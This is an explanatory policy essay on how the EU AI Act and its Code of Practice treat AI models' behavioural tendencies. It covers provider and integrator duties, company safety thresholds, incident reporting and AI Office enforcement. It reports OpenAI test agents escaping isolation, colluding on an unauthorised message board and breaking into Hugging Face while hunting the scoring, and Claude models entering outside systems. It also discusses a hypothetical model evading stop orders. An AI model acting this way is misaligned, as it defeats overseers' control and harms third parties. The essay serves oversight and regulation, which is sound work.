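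Third, an integrator might use the model in a way the provider warned against. For example, a software firm might run the model unattended in a power grid's control room, although the laboratory's documentation says nobody should. The firm has probably broken its licence, and if its product is high-risk, the firm carries the system duties for the purpose it chose. The warning helps the laboratory but doesn't end its responsibility, since the Code treats inappropriate use as a source of systemic risk too. If the laboratory finds that thirty customers are ignoring the warning, it can no longer treat the use as unlikely. It may have to tighten the licence, cut off access or make the model safe enough for that use.

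The fourth case is a tendency that the provider never disclosed to its customers. If the laboratory measured the 5% rate near deadlines and reported it to the AI Office in the Model Report, and no customer asked about it, the laboratory has probably still followed the Transparency Chapter. It is unclear whether it has also met Article 53(1)(b), for the reasons given above. If the laboratory never found the tendency, it had nothing to disclose, and the question is whether it tested properly under the Code. In either case, an integrator with a high-risk system must manage the risk, although it may be the last to learn of it.

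In the fourth case, if a national authority finds that an integrator's system breaks the Act and presents a risk, it can order the integrator to fix or withdraw the system within 15 working days at most. Only the Commission can enforce the rules on model providers, so the authority can't order the laboratory to retrain the model. It can ask the Commission to use its powers, but in the meantime the integrator may have to withdraw its product for a fault it can't repair.

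### Who should carry more?

The main argument for placing more responsibility on providers is that they can fix a tendency once for everybody. When the laboratory retrained its model, the model evaded stop orders less often for every customer. Otherwise, 500 customers would each have had to add their own safeguard, and some would have done it badly. Providers also have the weights, tests and specialist staff, while many integrators are small. CDT's point about a loan assistant built on a biased model applies to most propensities, because the integrator can do little about the model itself.

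Integrators make the decisions that most often turn a model's tendency into harm. They choose the tools, the deadline and whether anyone is on duty at night. Gardhouse and colleagues are right that a provider can't anticipate every combination of these choices. If the provider had to answer for all of them, it would have reason to forbid uses it couldn't check, including many harmless ones. And an integrator with no responsibility would have little reason to keep a person monitoring the model.

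Both arguments are sound, but they concern different tasks. A provider is better placed to find and reduce a tendency, and an integrator to limit its effects in a product. The current rules fit this division reasonably well for high-risk systems, at least as written and from the end of 2027. For other products, limiting those effects is mostly voluntary for the integrator, even when the underlying model poses systemic risk.

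Requiring integrators to assess every product would be excessive, since most assistants can't do much damage. Two narrower changes would help more. First, the documentation form could include a field for known propensities and the conditions in which they appear, so that the hosting company would learn about deadlines without having to know to ask. Providers might object that this reveals trade secrets or shows attackers where a model is weak. The form already binds its recipients to confidentiality, but a secret shared with thousands of integrators would be hard to keep, so a provider might have to describe some weaknesses in general terms. Second, integrators whose products can act on real systems could be required to tell the provider when the model disobeys an operator, even if nothing breaks. An email or an automatic log entry would be enough, and the laboratory could then see all 230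 evasions instead of only the few that caused trouble.

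## How have providers and the AI Office applied these duties so far?

Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their Framework, but Measure 10.2 of the Code requires them to publish only a summary, on the same conditions as for a Model Report. Outsiders therefore have to judge how companies treat propensities mostly from the safety policies that companies choose to publish, which may differ from the Frameworks the AI Office receives.

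### Thresholds in the published policies

Companies revise these policies often. The table uses the versions of 2025, the year in which the six companies signed the Code.

| Company and policy | What the thresholds measure | Role of propensities |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April) | Capability in biology and chemistry, cyberattack and AI self-improvement | Evidence that a model follows instructions can count as a safeguard |
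| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May) | Capability to help make weapons and to do AI research | Once a model can do a junior researcher's job, Anthropic must explain how it has reduced the risk of misaligned goals |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework (September) | Capability, including manipulation and the ability to evade oversight | It treats misalignment through what a model could do to undermine human control |
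| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February) | Capability in weapons, cyberattack and autonomy | No propensity threshold |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework (February) | Capability in weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research | No propensity threshold |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August) | How often a model lies under pressure, and how often it answers prohibited requests | The thresholds are propensities |

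xAI is the exception. For loss of control, its policy of August 2025 used MASK, a benchmark that puts pressure on a model to contradict what it has elsewhere shown it believes. xAI would release a model if it lied in fewer than half of the cases. That is a lenient limit, since a model that lied 49 times in 100 would pass. It also fits the Code awkwardly, since a signatory that used only a dishonesty rate would have the optional part of Measure 4.1 without the capability tiers.

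The other five companies' thresholds have the usual weakness of capability-based tiers, although OpenAI and Anthropic would consider a model's behaviour when choosing safeguards. METR's 2025 comparison of twelve companies' published policies didn't include Mistral AI, another signatory.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a useful neutral comparison because METR doesn't sell models. The template bases its tiers on capabilities. For example, a model reaches the cyber tier when it can solve half of the attack exercises that would take a median human expert eight hours. It reaches one of the loss-of-control tiers when it could sabotage critical work inside the company that built it.

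Propensities also help the company decide which risks to assess beyond the four specified ones, and they guide the safeguards once a model reaches a tier. A company whose model is capable of sabotage must use state-of-the-art methods to reduce the model's tendency to commit it, for example by avoiding training exercises that reward similar behaviour. Before selling the model, the company must also work on the risk with customers who would use it in critical infrastructure, although the Code only encourages that kind of cooperation. A capability thus triggers the precautions, and a propensity is one of the things they address, which is probably the most natural way to follow Measure 4.1.

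The template also covers propensities incompletely, although it is meant to include them. Its list of propensities leaves out lawlessness, and the August summary requires strong elicitation only "to avoid underestimating model capabilities". METR's November 2025 version goes somewhat further by having the company monitor propensities after release and repeat the full assessment whenever they change materially.

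### What companies publish about individual models

When a signatory publishes a summary of a Model Report, the Code requires high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards, but not measured rates. A signatory could therefore describe a model's tendency to resist being stopped as "low" without giving a number or naming a test.

Some companies publish more than that in system cards, which describe a model's tests and which they were already issuing before the Code existed. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model had given deceptive answers in 2.1% of a sample of conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, compared with 4.8% for its predecessor o3. An official would want this kind of figure because it comes from expected use and can be compared between models. But OpenAI did the counting, and nobody outside the company could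 repeat it without the conversations.

In July 2026, just before the AI Office gained its powers, OpenAI outlined how its work on safety, security and transparency aligned with the Code, according to Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported that OpenAI's blog post counted pre-release tests, system cards, a network of outside testers and its public Model Spec among the foundations of its governance. The Model Spec sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, so it resembles the specification that Measure 7.1 requires. These practices are sensible, but readers can't learn from a list of them how far a particular model departs from the specification, or how large a departure would stop a release.

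### Reporting a serious incident

Under Article 55, providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and Measure 9.3 sets deadlines for these reports. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough for a deadline to start running.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
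| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The signatory must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

Under Measure 9.2, incident reports must include the dates, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model involved, and the signatory's response. The signatory must also analyse the root cause, describing the outputs that led to the incident and whatever contributed to them, such as the inputs and any safeguards that failed. It must also report patterns from its monitoring that are probably connected to the incident, including near misses.

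The near misses and the root cause matter most for propensities. The AI Office may be able to use them to judge whether the model is inclined to do the same thing again, while a description of the harm covers only what happened once.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of how well they could exploit software weaknesses. They got out of the isolated environment they were supposed to work in and reached the internet. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that they were looking for the solution to the test, and that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions. The models and datasets that Hugging Face's customers use were not affected.

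METR's independent investigation, published on 26 August, gives a slightly different motive, concluding that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. It also found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated from each other, had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

OpenAI could blame the test setting. The models were instructed to carry out attacks, and they did so outside the test environment only because its isolation failed. On this argument, the same models would have harmed nobody in a tighter environment.

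The failed isolation made the attack possible, but it doesn't explain why the agents carried it out. They had to leave their environment to reach Hugging Face, and the testers hadn't asked them to attack a real company. At least two entries on the Code's list fit this behaviour. The agents departed from what their testers intended. Their behaviour also fits the Code's definition of lawlessness, which compares a model's conduct with a person's, because a person who broke into another firm's systems to do better in an exam would be breaking the law. The message board may fit a third entry, collusion with other AI.

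The incident therefore reflected both a propensity and a fault in the setting, and the root-cause analysis in Measure 9.2 can cover both. It is much weaker evidence of how often the propensity would appear elsewhere. Seven hundred of the 1,200 agents is 58%, but the agents were reading each other's messages, so the result is closer to one trial than to 1,200 independent ones. The test also rewarded breaking into things, which most customers' tasks don't. A better measurement would run the same models in a sealed copy of the environment, with and without an instruction to stay inside it, and compare how often the behaviour occurs.

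Anthropic's incidents look different. After the news from OpenAI, it reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* attributes them to a mistake by Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, which left the models connected to the real internet when they should have been in a simulation. An attack on a real server is weaker evidence of a model's inclinations if the model had good reason to think it was in an exercise. The setting seems to explain more of what happened here, although a careful model might have noticed that the servers were real and stopped.

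### Who reported what

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company established on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. If the incident counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, its first report to the AI Office was due by 25 July. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the Act through it, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Commission officials contradicted him, and one of them says in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission before they went public. The officials are better placed to know, but they didn't give the day, so it isn't certain whether OpenAI met the deadline.

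OpenAI reported this incident but not two others. In one, its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board. The other came to light in September, when independent security researchers wrote that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software register, in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered weakness. OpenAI said the agents had used the register for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the rest. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with the company, but had received no formal incident report.

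Euractiv infers that OpenAI may read "serious incident" narrowly, and notes that the law isn't clear about how serious an incident has to be. A break-in that damages nothing doesn't clearly meet the Act's definition, even though the Code sets a deadline for reporting cyberattacks. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

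Both of the other cases arguably belonged in the reports on Hugging Face, even if neither was serious by itself. Agents that improvise a message board on somebody else's website show a similar tendency to agents that do it inside a test. Under Measure 9.2, these reports should include connected patterns and near misses, but only those that a signatory detects in its monitoring after release, and OpenAI could answer that it didn't find these cases that way. The AI Office would then lack the information that distinguishes a one-off failure from a propensity.

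### Does the Act cover a model that is still under test?

The Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers who spoke to the press concluded that the Act therefore didn't cover the summer's incidents. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory to collect data, so an accidental escape doesn't qualify.

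The Commission disagrees with the lawyers. One of its representatives told Euronews that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports a second argument, from people familiar with the Commission's plans, that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives this argument some support, because it obliges providers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The word "development" would add little if the duty excluded everything before the sale.

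The lawyers can reply that Article 55 binds providers, and that a company becomes the provider of a model only by placing it on the market. On that reading, the duty covers the development of models that are already on the market or later reach it, but not of models that never leave the laboratory. The Commission could respond by citing the Guidelines' broad view of a model's lifecycle. If the agents ran on further-trained versions of a model OpenAI was already selling, the tests were part of that model's lifecycle and the duties applied. The exemption is a much stronger defence if the agents came from a new pre-training run.

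The Code covers development and internal use more clearly than the Act does, so its duties apply to a tendency that shows up in a signatory's tests. However, the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after its powers began. The legal-news site Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. The earlier date must be right, or very nearly so, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, reported that the Office had already sent the requests that week. Mätzler also represents model providers and had seen how the Office dealt with them.

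There were two sets. One went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. The other went to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission hadn't written to all of them, because it had already been in close contact with some. She described four subjects:

- how the company stops people or AI from stealing the model
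- how much access it gives to outside evaluators
- what it does with safety recommendations from outside
- how it monitors the use of a model after release

None of these questions is directly about what a model is inclined to do. The closest are those about evaluators and monitoring, the two main ways to check whether a provider's claim about a propensity is true.

Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents became public in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. They had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Act's Scientific Panel, without naming any company, that the Office's questions about security included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

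By December the Commission had sent each company two requests and received answers (on 24 November, according to KultureGeek). It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since. The last question is the closest the AI Office has publicly come to asking about propensities, because a company that had learned something about its models' propensities should have changed its risk assessment.

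On 4 December, Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. If the Commission opens proceedings and finds a breach, it can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has not yet found a breach or imposed a penalty in these cases.

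### Independent and embedded evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires a signatory to have qualified, independent external evaluators assess its model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. A signatory is exempt only if its model qualifies for the shorter route for similar models, or if it looked early for suitable evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Signatories must give evaluators enough access, information and time to do the work.

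This requirement could greatly improve how propensities are assessed, because a provider's engineers tend to test the situations they have thought of, and outsiders will think of others. But under the Code, the signatory chooses and usually pays the evaluator, so the improvement depends heavily on what "qualified" and "independent" mean.

The AI Office has started to define what makes an external evaluator qualified and independent. On 15 July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises the result. Evaluators should know the field of the risk, have the skills to test for it, and be free of the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The participants were broadly positive but asked for clarification,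 particularly about how to score financial and managerial independence. The Office published its answers on 21 October and described them as its current views, which may change.

It is hard for testers to be financially independent when a few companies buy most of the tests. Their skill matters too, because in Anthropic's incidents the testing partner made the mistake in the set-up.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies embed outside evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had promised the same for OpenAI. An embedded evaluator could watch training and internal use for months, which would suit assessing propensities better than a few weeks of testing before release. In the Hugging Face case, the behaviour appeared during an internal test, well before Appendix 3.5 would have brought in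 outside evaluators. But someone who works in a company's offices with its staff and tools may struggle to stay free of operational influence, which is one of the AI Office's criteria. An embedded evaluator would meet more of those criteria if a third party paid them.

### Can the AI Office check a provider's claims?

AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the AI Office has added 38 staff to monitor AI companies. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, and can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts. Employees can report their companies through a confidential tool, and integrators have a separate channel. But the same staff must also handle copyright, transparency rules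 for chatbots and AI systems built into large platforms.

Critics worry less about the Office's powers than about whether it will use them. Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to the Commission's president and to Virkkunen to ask for early and active enforcement. Chloé Touzet, policy lead at SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, expects the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". She argues in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, criticised Europe's silence after the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission must also expect a reaction from the US government, since President Trump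 has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August 2026 as cooperative, but thinks the requests show that it now expects companies to have their documents ready. He adds that the form's title, "Simple request for information", understated how much the Office asked for.

Documents can show whether a provider has tested for a propensity, how it set its limit and whether its conclusions follow from its results, but not whether the results are right. To check the results, the Office can evaluate a model itself and demand access to it if the information it has received is insufficient. A small team could do this for a single claim. For example, the Office could repeat the 600 runs needed to check the laboratory's claim about stop orders in one customer's setting, and a handful of evasions in the first hundred would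 refute the claim. The Office couldn't do this for every model and tendency, but a provider that doesn't know which claim the Office will check has a reason to be careful with all of them.

Spot checks won't detect behaviour that appears only during training or internal tests, because the AI Office isn't present for those. The Office therefore depends on the provider to notice the behaviour, recognise it as serious and report it. In the RubyGems case, the public learned about the agents from independent researchers four months after the event.
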